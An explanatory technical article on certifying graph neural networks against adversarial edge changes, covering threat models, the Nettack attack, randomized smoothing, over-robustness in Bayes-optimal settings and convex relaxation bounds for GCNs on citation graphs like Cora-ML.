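# Certified robustness of graph neural networks to changes in the graph's edges

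## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and what a certificate promises

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, such as people and their friendships or scientific papers and their citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes an output for each node from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Because the output depends on the edges, anyone who can add or remove edges can influence it. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of a fake-news detector on a social network, which people spreading fake news have a strong incentive to fool. A robustness certificate is a proof that no set of changes within a stated budget alters a given prediction, however the attacker chooses them.

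### Classifying papers in a citation graph

Most research on such certificates concerns node classification, in which a model is given one large graph and the classes of a few nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. The running example here is Cora-ML, a graph whose nodes are scientific papers and whose edges are citations. Each paper has 2,879 binary features recording which words occur in its abstract. The seven classes include neural networks, theory and probabilistic models.

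The raw Cora-ML data has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges. Bojchevski and colleagues ignore the direction of citations and keep only the largest connected component, which leaves 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, the sizes used below. Each edge touches two nodes, so the average degree (number of neighbours) is about 6. The graph is sparse, with an edge between roughly one pair of nodes in 500. PubMed, a larger graph that many of the same papers use, has 19,717 nodes, 44,324 edges and three classes. Some papers also report results on Cora, a different graph with 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, and its figures are not interchangeable with those for Cora-ML.

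The standard model for this task is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $X$ for the matrix of node features. Adding the identity matrix, $\tilde{A} = A + I$, links every node to itself. Let $\tilde{D}$ be the diagonal matrix of row sums of $\tilde{A}$, so that $\tilde{D}_{vv}$ is the degree of $v$ plus one. One GCN layer is then

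$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X,$$

where $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function, usually $\max(0,\cdot)$. For a single node $v$ with degree $d_v$ this amounts to a weighted sum over $v$ and its neighbours,

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

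The usual GCN has two such layers. The second produces one score per class, called a logit, and the GCN predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the gap between the largest logit and the next largest. Training adjusts the weights to fit the few labelled nodes, typically 20 per class, or 140 of the 2,810 papers in Cora-ML.

With so few labels, the edges carry much of the information. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer GCN and 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignores edges. Such a feature-only baseline is immune to edge attacks.

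### Why a few edges are enough

One layer mixes in the features of a node's direct neighbours, and a second layer mixes in features from the neighbours' neighbours. A GCN with $k$ layers therefore reaches $k$ hops, and the nodes and edges that can influence the prediction for $v$ make up the receptive field of $v$. (Papers count layers differently. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, include the input as a layer, so their $L$-layer network reaches $L-1$ hops.) Because the formula also uses node degrees, the prediction of a two-layer GCN shifts slightly when an edge is added or removed between a node two hops from $v$ and one further out.

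If the attacker can only alter features, nothing outside the target's receptive field matters. Zügner and Günnemann therefore cut the matrices down to the target's neighbourhood before they compute anything. Edge insertion takes away most of that advantage, because one new edge at $v$ can bring any node in the graph, along with all of that node's neighbours, into the receptive field.

The formula also shows why nodes with few neighbours are fragile. Suppose a paper has two neighbours, each of degree 5, and the attacker links it to a paper of another class that previously had one neighbour. The new neighbour then has weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 3} \approx 0.29$, each old neighbour $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 6} \approx 0.20$, and the paper itself $0.25$. The false citation has about 30% of the total weight, more than either real citation or the paper's own abstract. If the paper had 50 neighbours of degree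 5 instead, the false citation would have under 3%. Since the average degree in Cora-ML is 6, most of its papers are closer to the first case than the second.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced an attack called Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Nettack replaces the GCN with a simplified linear version, scores every allowed change of a single edge or feature by how much it reduces the target node's margin, makes the most damaging change, and repeats until the budget runs out. The researchers picked 40 correctly classified target nodes, both easy and hard, in each of five random splits of the data, and allowed $d+2$ changes for a node of degree $d$. When they retrained a GCN on the altered Cora-ML graph, the share of targets it classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Randomly adding edges to nodes of other classes lowered the share only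 to 0.61, so the damage comes mainly from choosing the changes well.

Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a larger budget for targets with more neighbours, because they had observed that well-connected nodes are harder to attack. A node with 100 neighbours had a budget of 102 changes. Accuracy fell from 0.878 to 0.003 among targets with one to five neighbours and from 1.0 to 0.05 among those with more than 100. Because the budgets differed, these results don't show that a high degree gives almost no protection. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack as a test.

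### What the attacker may change

Every certificate starts from a threat model, an exact description of the changes the attacker can make. The threat model has to limit these changes, because an attacker who could rewrite the whole graph could make the network give almost any answer.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, so the model's weights stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training and so also influences the weights. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is more realistic for node classification, because the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training and the model's owner normally trains on whatever graph is available. Poisoning is also harder to analyse, because the analysis has to trace the effect of a changed edge through the entire training run. Most certificates in the literature, including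 that of Bojchevski and colleagues, are for evasion.

Attacks also differ in whether they change node features, by flipping entries of $X$, or graph structure, by flipping entries of $A$. In Nettack's tests on its simplified model, structure changes did more damage than feature changes, and combining them did the most. The two kinds of change require different proofs. Zügner and Günnemann published the first certificate for GCNs, which covered only feature changes, and left edge changes to future work. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first method for certifying robustness to edge changes. It applies to a family of models related to PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by following links.

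Then there is the amount. A global budget caps the number of changes in the whole graph, while a local budget caps the number at each node. Bojchevski and Günnemann combine the two. They let the user declare some edges fixed, meaning beyond the attacker's reach, and call the remaining node pairs fragile. If $E$ is the original edge set and $E'$ the altered one, an allowed graph keeps all fixed edges, differs from the original in at most $B$ edges overall, and differs in at most $b_v$ edges at each node $v$:

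$$|E'\setminus E| + |E\setminus E'| \le B, \qquad |E'_v\setminus E_v| + |E_v\setminus E'_v| \le b_v \ \text{ for all } v.$$

Bojchevski and colleagues drop the local budget and limit additions and deletions separately, allowing at most $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges anywhere in the graph. For the same total number of changes, an attacker with only a global budget is stronger because it can concentrate them on one node. Twenty changes at a paper with three citations leave little of its original neighbourhood, whereas the same number spread over the graph, with at most two per node, do only minor damage.

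Budgets from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and they may not even use the same unit. Bojchevski and Günnemann count directed edges, so adding or removing one undirected citation is two changes.

### The definition

Let $f_v(G)$ be the class that a model $f$ predicts for node $v$ on graph $G$, and let $\mathcal{B}(G)$ be the set of all graphs that the threat model allows, $G$ itself included. A certificate for $v$ is a proof that

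$$f_v(G') = f_v(G) \quad \text{for every } G' \in \mathcal{B}(G).$$

For a model that classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, the same definition works with the index $v$ removed. An equivalent form uses the margin. Write $y$ for the predicted class and $z_{v,c}(G')$ for the logit of class $c$ on the altered graph. The prediction is stable if the worst-case margin

$$m^*_v = \min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G)} \ \min_{c\neq y} \left( z_{v,y}(G') - z_{v,c}(G') \right)$$

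is positive.

A direct check would run the model on every allowed graph. Cora-ML has $2{,}810 \cdot 2{,}809/2 = 3{,}946{,}645$ node pairs, and an attacker can flip any of them, adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. One flip gives 3.9 million possible graphs, which is few enough to test. Two flips give about 7.8 trillion, which would take 90 days to test at a million graphs per second, and three flips would take more than 300,000 years. If the attacker can only delete edges, there are fewer graphs to test because Cora-ML has only 7,981 edges. Two deletions give about 32 million graphs, but ten give about $3 \times 10^{32}$.

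A strong attack can show that a prediction is not robust by finding a graph in $\mathcal{B}(G)$ that flips it. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so running an attack cannot replace an exhaustive search for proving robustness.

Certificates are possible because they need only a provable lower bound on $m^*_v$, not its exact value. If the bound is positive, so is the worst-case margin. Zügner and Günnemann obtain such a bound by enlarging the set over which they minimise until the problem becomes easy to solve. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum. For the same reason, a certificate can ignore extra restrictions on the attacker. Nettack, for instance, accepts only changes that leave the graph's degree distribution looking natural, and a certificate that covers all changes within the budget covers those too.

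A certification method is sound if it never certifies a node whose predicted class would change under some allowed set of edge changes. Soundness is the minimum requirement, and even a method that certifies nothing meets it. Sound methods differ in how much they certify, which papers report in several ways.

The certified radius of a node is the largest budget for which the method proves its prediction stable. When additions and deletions are counted separately, the largest budgets form a boundary of pairs $(r_a, r_d)$, where $r_a$ counts additions and $r_d$ counts deletions. A node may tolerate many deletions but hardly any additions. To guarantee stability against any $r$ changes of either kind, the method certifies every pair with $r_a + r_d = r$. The certified ratio at a given budget is the share of nodes with a certificate for it, and certified accuracy is the share with both such a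 certificate and a correct prediction.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, report a certified accuracy of 0.49 on Cora at 15 edges. This means that the model classified 49% of the test nodes correctly, with a proof that adding or deleting 15 edges could not change the answer. Their framework can allow the attacker to change edges between any two nodes or only edges that involve the target node, and a certificate for 15 changes covers far more possible attacks in the first case.

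Tightness is the property easiest to misread. A bound is tight if nobody can improve it without using more information about the model. Wang and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and returns the majority vote. Their certificate uses only the probabilities with which the classes win votes. They prove that for any change larger than the certified radius, there is some classifier with compatible vote probabilities whose majority vote flips or ends in a tie. That classifier need not resemble the GCN under test, or any GCN that a person would train. The actual network may well withstand much larger changes, but a certificate based only on vote probabilities cannot show this.

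### Hard cases

A wrong prediction can have a certificate, because the definition compares the model's output with its own output on the original graph, not with the true class. A model that assigns every paper to the same class therefore has a certified ratio of 100% at any budget. Certified accuracy is meant to expose such cases. Some authors define the certificate using the margin from the true class, so a misclassified node has a negative margin even on the original graph and cannot be certified. Bojchevski and Günnemann allow either choice.

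*A failed certificate does not show that an attack exists.* Suppose the worst-case margin of a node is 0.1 and a method's lower bound for it is −0.3. The node is robust, but the method cannot prove it. Zügner and Günnemann therefore also look for a counterexample. Their computation yields, as a by-product, a candidate for the most harmful allowed change, and they run the exact GCN on it. If the prediction flips, the node is provably not robust. If the bound is negative and the prediction does not flip, the node remains undecided, and the number of undecided nodes directly measures how loose the method is. An exact method leaves no node undecided because it computes the worst-case margin itself.

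A probabilistic certificate can be wrong because smoothing methods cannot compute the vote probabilities exactly and must estimate them from samples. Bojchevski and colleagues draw a million altered graphs and compute a lower confidence limit for the winning class at level $\alpha = 0.01$. The limit exceeds the true probability in at most 1% of cases, so each node's certificate holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Over all 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML, this error rate permits, on average, up to 28 certificates that rest on an overestimate, although those nodes may still be stable. Anyone who needs all 2,810 certificates to hold together with 99% confidence can divide $\alpha$ by the number of nodes, which requires more samples or gives smaller radii. The error rate also assumes a single run, so it no longer applies if someone repeats the sampling until a node passes and keeps only the successful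 run.

The definition considers attacks on a given graph $G$, but a citation graph that an analyst receives may already have been attacked. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate still helps, because it guarantees that the model gives the clean graph and the observed one the same prediction if the clean graph lies in the allowed set around the observed one. The budgets for adding and deleting edges switch roles, however, since undoing an added edge means deleting it. Protection against edges that somebody has already inserted therefore requires a certificate for deletions.

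### What an adaptive attack can and cannot do

Heuristic defenses modify the model or clean the graph without any proof of robustness. Many looked strong until someone designed an adaptive attack, which is an attack tailored to a particular defense, and Bojchevski and Günnemann describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game. Researchers evaluate these defenses by running known attacks, each of which tries only a tiny part of $\mathcal{B}(G)$. A defense can withstand those attacks and still fail on other graphs in the same set, where an adaptive attacker searches.

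A certificate proves that no graph in the allowed set flips the prediction. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the training data and the certificate itself, and has unlimited computing power. In this sense Bojchevski and colleagues call certificates "by definition unbreakable", though probabilistic certificates are subject to sampling error.

A certificate protects only against the changes in its threat model. A certificate for two added edges gives no guarantee against three. One for edge changes does not cover an attacker who also rewrites an abstract, and one that assumes a fixed set of nodes does not cover an attacker who publishes a new paper with misleading citations. An attacker who reads the certificate can look for the easiest attack it doesn't cover.

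A certificate also holds only for the model it was computed for. A smoothing certificate applies to the majority-vote classifier. A company that certifies the vote but deploys the underlying GCN alone to save computing time has no guarantee. An evasion certificate assumes fixed weights, so if the owner of a citation graph retrains the model every month on the latest graph, last month's certificates do not apply to the new weights. Certifying the new model restores the guarantee against later changes, but it does not protect against edges that an attacker added before the retraining and that influenced the new weights.

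## How much robustness to edge changes is wanted

A larger certified radius is not always better. A model can reach a larger radius by relying less on the edges, and one that ignores them has an unlimited radius. The value of a radius depends on what the model gives up to reach it and on whether the correct answer is the same for every graph within that radius.

### The feature-only baseline as a yardstick

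The feature-only baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses no edges in training or prediction. Its certified accuracy against edge changes therefore equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, which covers changes made before training, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a model's certified accuracy against edge changes trivial where it is below the MLP's accuracy, and they leave that part of the curve out of their plots. The same rule works for evasion, where the edges change after training.

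Suppose an MLP classifies 74% of the test nodes correctly and a GNN has a certified accuracy of 60% at five edges. At least 60% of the GNN's answers will be right after any attack that changes five edges, while 74% of the MLP's answers will be right however many edges an attack changes. This comparison covers only what has been proved about each model, so the GNN may still do better than the MLP under every real attack.

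The comparison is fair only if the attacker cannot change the features, since an attacker who rewrites abstracts can fool the MLP too. Both models must also train on the same labelled nodes. On Cora, a two-layer network without edges reached an accuracy of 0.559 with 20 labels per class, while the MLP of Gosch, Chen and colleagues reached 0.678 when trained on 30% of the nodes (812 papers). Both exceed the certified accuracy of 0.49 that Wang and colleagues report on Cora for 15 edge changes, so by this comparison their certificate adds nothing at that number of changes.

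Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so a certificate can preserve at most the GNN's lead over the MLP on the unaltered graph. Gosch, Chen and colleagues measured these accuracies for the GCN and two other GNNs: the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which classifies nodes from their features and then spreads the predictions along the edges.

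| Dataset | MLP | GCN | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 85.1 |
| CiteSeer | 70.4 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 67.8 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 83.4 |
| PubMed | 73.1 | 83.7 | 79.0 | 87.5 |

On Cora-ML, the GCN is more accurate than the MLP by about 5 points, and APPNP by 11. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, the GCN is less accurate than the MLP, so its certified accuracy can't exceed the MLP's accuracy, even at a budget of zero edge changes.

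One objection is that the rule compares averages, and two models can be right about different nodes. Suppose the MLP is right about 74 of 100 papers, and the GNN has correct, certified answers for 60, including 15 that the MLP gets wrong. The GNN fails the test, even though its answers for those 15 papers are certified and the MLP's are wrong with or without an attack. The owner does not know which papers these are, but can still use the GNN's answer wherever it has a certificate for $r$ changes on the observed graph, and the MLP's answer elsewhere. If the attacker made at most $r$ changes, each certified answer is the same as the GNN's answer on the clean graph. The combined answer for a node is then always either the GNN's answer on the clean graph or the MLP's, so an attack cannot harm any paper that both models had right.

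The accuracy that a certificate has to beat also depends on how informative the node features are. If the nodes have no features, an MLP can do no better than always predict the most common class, and almost any certificate guarantees a higher accuracy. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) computed the best possible accuracy with and without edges on artificial two-class graphs whose feature quality they could set. With nearly useless features, the best classifier reaches 50.8% without edges and 89.7% with them. With good features, the figures are 92.6% and 97.4%, so certified accuracy can exceed the best accuracy without edges by at most 4.8 points.

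### When the correct answer changes

Researchers who study adversarial attacks assume that the attacker's small change doesn't affect the correct answer. A person can check this for a photograph by looking at it, but not for a graph of thousands of nodes, and a few edges may be most of a node's edges.

The correct answer is computable in the artificial graphs of Gosch, Sturm and colleagues. Each graph has 1,000 nodes. A contextual stochastic block model assigns each node one of two classes at random, then draws its features from a normal distribution centred on the average of its class. The two averages are $K$ standard deviations apart. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p = 0.63\%$ if they have the same class and $q = 0.15\%$ if they do not. A node therefore has, on average, about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other, which resembles Cora.

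Since the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a node belongs to its class rather than the other. For a node with features $x$ and class average $\mu$ (the other class has average $-\mu$), with $s$ neighbours of its own class and $o$ of the other, the odds are roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{own class})}{P(\text{other class})} \approx e^{2\mu^{\top}x}\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{s-o}.$$

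The formula omits absent edges because their effects nearly cancel when the classes are equally large. Each neighbour of the node's own class multiplies the odds by $p/q = 4.2$, and each neighbour of the other class divides them by 4.2. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no classifier is more accurate on average.

Nettack allows three edge changes at a node of degree one. Suppose the node's single edge leads to a neighbour of its own class, its features equal the average of that class, and $K = 1.5$. The features alone give odds of $e^{K^2/2} \approx 3.1$ to 1 in favour of the node's class, and the edge raises the odds to about 13 to 1. Adding one edge to the other class brings the odds back to 3.1, a second lowers them to 0.73, and a third to 0.17. The other class is therefore more probable after two changes, and nearly six times as probable after three. A certificate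 for three edges at this node would prove that the model keeps giving an answer that the data no longer support. With $K = 3$, the features alone give odds of 90 to 1, and the original class is still more probable after all three changes.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues counted how often this happens by linking each test node to nodes of the other class and checking whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The table gives the percentage of nodes for which it changed, where $d$ is the node's degree.

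| Quality of features ($K$) | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | $d+2$ edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 38.2 | 92.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

Requiring the altered graph to look natural, as Nettack does with the degree distribution, does not prevent such changes. An attacker can replace the edges $(i,j)$ and $(u,v)$ with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$, which leaves all four degrees unchanged. If $i$ and $j$ belong to one class and $u$ and $v$ to the other, both new edges link different classes.

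A classifier is over-robust at a node if it agrees with a reference classifier on the original graph but keeps its answer on some allowed graph where the reference classifier's answer changes. In an adversarial example, the reference classifier's answer stays the same and the model's changes. In the artificial graphs, the reference is the Bayes classifier. A model is therefore over-robust at a node if its answer there is correct and certified against up to three edge changes, but the Bayes classifier's answer changes within three changes.

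Gosch, Sturm and colleagues measured over-robustness in ordinary GNNs by counting how many edges can change, relative to a node's degree, before the prediction changes, and then computing the share of this robustness that lies beyond the point where the correct answer changes. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the degree, the share was 30.3% under an attack that adds neighbours from the other class whose features closely resemble the target's. Such edges barely affect a GCN's prediction because it averages features and doesn't take the neighbours' known labels as input. Under Nettack, which chooses edges to fool the model, the share was still 11.4%.

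The remedy they tested is label propagation, which supplies the missing labels. It starts from the known classes, fills in the GNN's predictions for the other nodes, and repeatedly averages these values along the edges. Adding it to the GCN reduced the share from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy, and often raised robustness to genuine adversarial examples.

The evidence from real graphs is weaker, because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for Cora-ML. Under a similar attack, the GCN's prediction for the median Cora-ML paper with one neighbour stayed the same through more than ten edge changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues suspect over-robustness among the most stable quarter of predictions, but they cannot confirm it. But Nettack fooled a retrained GCN on nearly all low-degree targets in the same dataset. A GCN's predictions can thus be unaffected by many edges that ought to matter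 and still change when an attacker alters a few well-chosen ones.

Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on how the new edges came about. If somebody forges three citations, the paper's topic stays the same. The artificial model draws a node's class before its edges, so later tampering does not alter the class. The Bayes classifier changes its answer because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the graph. A classifier's owner who expects forged edges may want the stability that the definition counts as excessive. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues consider instead an attacker who takes over a social media account and tries to stay undetected. The new links are then real evidence about who controls the account, and a classification certified not to change would protect the attacker.

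They also prove that robustness and accuracy need not conflict for a single newly added node. If the Bayes classifier is the reference, minimising ordinary, adversarial and over-robust errors together yields a Bayes classifier. The theorem assumes that the model can represent that classifier, and the result follows partly from the definitions, since the Bayes classifier has no adversarial or over-robust errors when compared with itself.

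### Edge changes with unequal costs

A budget of three edges counts additions and deletions equally, but one is usually easier for an attacker than the other. In a citation graph, an author can add unnecessary references to a new paper but can hardly remove a citation from a published one. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that real adversaries may not be able to change arbitrary edges, so robustness matters much more in some settings than in others.

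Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, let the user set a cost $c_+$ for each added edge and $c_-$ for each deleted one. The attacker can then make any combination of changes with

$$c_+\, r_a + c_-\, r_d \le \epsilon.$$

Setting both costs to 1 gives the ordinary budget, and setting one to infinity forbids that kind of change. Doubling both costs has the same effect as halving $\epsilon$, so once $\epsilon$ is chosen, only the ratio of the costs matters. If a method already certifies pairs $(r_a, r_d)$, a node is safe at budget $\epsilon$ when the method certifies every pair whose total cost is at most $\epsilon$. The older deterministic certificates for GNNs allowed only costs of 1 or infinity, and Schuchardt and colleagues extended them to other values. Most of these extensions reduce to a knapsack problem, in which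 the attacker picks the most damaging changes that fit the budget.

For the single-edge node with $K = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 3$, suppose that an addition counts as 2 towards the attacker's budget and a deletion as 1. The attacker can delete the node's only edge and add one to the other class, which leaves odds of 0.73, so the correct answer still changes. If an addition counts as 3, the attacker can make one addition or one deletion but not both, so the odds stay at 3.1 or above and a certificate for the whole budget is desirable. A node with ten neighbours of its own class doesn't need this weighting, because its correct answer stays clear after any three changes.

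In this model, adding an edge from a node to the other class and deleting one to its own class have the same effect on the odds of its class. The reason to count additions and deletions differently against the budget is therefore that they take an attacker different amounts of effort. If the aim is to keep the node's correct class unchanged, the budget should instead grow with the node's degree.

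Costs also need a rule for comparing two graphs, because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. If edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 join four papers in a square, swapping the numbers of papers 2 and 3 replaces 1–2 and 3–4 in the edge list with 1–3 and 2–4. This counts as four changes, although the square is the same. Graph edit distance avoids this by taking the lowest total cost over all renumberings of the nodes.

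Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness in a way that accounts for renumbering the nodes. A prediction is robust if, after any change within the budget followed by any renumbering, the model returns the original classes once the renumbering is undone. Testing this directly looks infeasible, since even deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a given value is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known. But standard GNNs are equivariant, which means that renumbering the input nodes only renumbers the predictions in the same way. For an equivariant model, undoing the renumbering gives exactly the prediction for the changed graph, so the new notion holds whenever the ordinary one does. Existing certificates for equivariant GNNs thus already cover every graph within the same edit distance.

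Schuchardt and colleagues then varied the costs of adding and deleting edges for a GCN on Cora-ML. They used a smoothing certificate whose noise deleted existing edges with probability 0.8 and added absent ones with probability 0.001. Raising the cost of additions increased certified accuracy considerably at the same $\epsilon$, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. Higher costs always leave the attacker fewer options, so only the size of the increase is informative. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that adding edges is the more effective attack. The unequal noise probabilities may contribute to the difference. A certificate without random noise showed a similar pattern for the PageRank-related models of Bojchevski and Günnemann. Raising the cost of additions to 4 nearly tripled certified accuracy in some cases, whereas raising the cost of deletions from 1 to 4 gained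 at most 2.9 points on CiteSeer.

The pattern does not hold for every task. On a protein dataset, where a GNN classifies whole graphs that are far smaller and denser than a citation network, certified accuracy was 61.2% with deletions weighted 4 and additions weighted 1, and 55.6% with the weights swapped.

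## Convex relaxations for graph convolutional networks

Convex relaxation is one way to compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin of a GCN. It replaces the exact minimisation with a convex one over a larger set. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so standard solvers find the global minimum reliably. Researchers first developed the method for attackers who change node features, and the version for edge changes reuses most of its steps.

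### One minimisation for each rival class

Take a target node $t$ that the GCN assigns to class $y^*$, and write $f_t(X)_c$ for its logit for class $c$ when the features are $X$. For each rival class $y$, the worst-case margin over a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed feature matrices is

$$m_t(y^*,y) = \min_{\tilde{X}\in\mathcal{X}} \left( f_t(\tilde{X})_{y^*} - f_t(\tilde{X})_{y} \right).$$

Certifying a node of Cora-ML takes six minimisations, one for each rival class, and all six minima must be positive. Treating the rivals separately keeps the objective simple, because the difference between two logits is linear in the network's outputs, while the largest of several logits is not.

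Only the sign of the bound matters. If the true worst-case margin is 0.4, a bound of 0.05 gives the same certificate as a bound of 0.4, so quick and fairly crude bounds can be good enough.

### Relaxing the features and the ReLU units

In the threat model of Zügner and Günnemann, the attacker adds or removes words in the abstracts, at most $Q$ in total and at most $q$ in any one abstract. They set $q$ to 1% of the number of features and vary $Q$. In most of their comparisons $Q$ is 12, so $q$ has no effect on Cora-ML, where it is about 29. It does have an effect on PubMed, where 1% of the 500 features is 5.

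The exact minimisation is hard because the features can only be 0 or 1 and each hidden unit applies the ReLU function $\max(0,x)$, which bends at zero. The first relaxation lets every feature take any value between 0 and 1 and applies the budgets to the total amount of change. This makes the constraints linear, though it also allows impossible changes such as inserting 0.4 of a word.

Relaxing a ReLU first requires the range $[R,S]$ of inputs that the attacker can produce at that unit. Changing a word shifts the input by the word's weight times the message weight of the edge that carries it. For the upper end $S$, the method takes the $q$ changes that raise the input most in each neighbouring abstract and in the node's own, multiplies each by its message weight, and adds the $Q$ largest results to the current input. The lower end $R$ works the same way in the other direction. Suppose two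 papers cite only each other, so all message weights are 0.5. One hidden unit currently has input 1, and the most influential change in each abstract can shift the weighted word sum by 2 in either direction. With $q=1$ and $Q=2$, the attacker can move the input by at most $0.5\cdot 2 + 0.5\cdot 2 = 2$, so the range is $[-1,3]$. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this method gives the narrowest valid range for first-layer units.

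If the whole range is positive, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if the whole range is negative, its output is always 0. Neither case needs a relaxation. If the range includes both signs, the method lets the output $h$ take any value that satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(x-R)}{S-R}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle. For the range $[-1,3]$, the upper line is $0.75(x+1)$. It is exact at both ends, giving 0 at input $-1$ and 3 at input 3, but it gives 0.75 at input 0, where the true output is 0. The relaxation also allows each unit's output to be chosen separately, in combinations that no set of abstracts would produce. All the looseness of the final bound comes from these triangles, because allowing fractional words does not loosen it.

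### The dual bound

With both relaxations in place, solvers can solve the problem exactly as a linear program. However, the program has variables for every feature and hidden unit in the target's neighbourhood, and solving it for every node and rival class is slow. Stopping a solver early gives a value above the minimum, which can't serve as a lower bound. Zügner and Günnemann therefore use the dual, a second linear program that maximises. Any permitted choice of its variables, even a guess, gives a valid lower bound on the first program's minimum.

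For a GCN with one hidden layer, the dual amounts to replacing each uncertain ReLU with a straight line. If a unit has a negative coefficient in the margin, the attacker wants its output high, so the method substitutes the upper line of the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, the attacker wants the output low, so it substitutes $\omega x$ for some $\omega$ between 0 and 1, a line that never rises above the ReLU. For example, with a coefficient of $-0.4$ and an input range of $[-1,3]$, the relaxed unit contributes $-0.4 \cdot 0.75(x+1)$. At the current input of 1 this is $-0.6$, while the true contribution is $-0.4$.

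After these substitutions the bound is a linear function $\ell$ of the features. Changing word $d$ in abstract $n$ then lowers it by a fixed amount $\Delta_{nd}$, whatever else the attacker does, and changes that would raise it count as zero. The most harmful attack on the relaxed network is easy to find: keep the $q$ largest values of $\Delta$ in each abstract and take the $Q$ largest of those. Calling this set of changes $S_Q$, the bound is

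$$m_t(y^*,y) \ \ge\ \ell(X) - \sum_{(n,d)\in S_Q}\Delta_{nd}.$$

Each change has a fixed value, so the attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget over fractions of words. Zügner and Günnemann use this to prove that the linear program always has an optimal solution that changes only whole words. They also use the set $S_Q$ as the candidate attack that they test on the exact GCN.

The method could optimise $\omega$ at every unit, but a default of $S/(S-R)$, 0.75 in the example, works almost as well. Compared with optimising, using the default reduced the largest $Q$ for which a node had a certificate by an average of 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed. With the default, the whole calculation takes roughly as much computation as running the GCN once per class. With optimised $\omega$, the lower bound equalled the margin under the candidate attack for most nodes, so for those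 nodes it was the exact minimum of the relaxed problem.

### Nodes proved robust, proved fragile and undecided

Zügner and Günnemann trained GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units on 10% of the nodes, using the raw Cora-ML graph of 2,995 papers. At $Q=12$, they proved 54% of the Cora-ML nodes robust and about a quarter non-robust, leaving about a fifth undecided. On CiteSeer they proved only 17% robust and two thirds non-robust, leaving about a sixth undecided. The low certified share on CiteSeer is therefore mostly due to the GCN, since a perfect certificate could have added at most about 16 points. The undecided share never exceeded 30% for any $Q$ on the three datasets.

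On Cora-ML, almost all nodes certified for $Q \ge 50$ were in two-hop neighbourhoods where the GCN gave at least 80% of nodes the same class. Nodes of medium degree were the most robust. A node with few neighbours depends heavily on each of them, while a node with many gives the attacker more abstracts to choose from.

### Training a GCN for a larger bound

The lower bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can increase it directly. Let $g(y^*,y)$ be the lower bound for a labelled node of class $y^*$. Zügner and Günnemann add to the usual training loss the term

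$$\sum_{y\ne y^*}\max\{0,\; M - g(y^*,y)\},$$

which is zero once the bound exceeds a target $M$ for every rival. They chose $M = \log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 against each rival even under the worst allowed attack. Earlier work on ordinary neural networks put the worst-case margins into the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins without limit and so encourages overconfidence.

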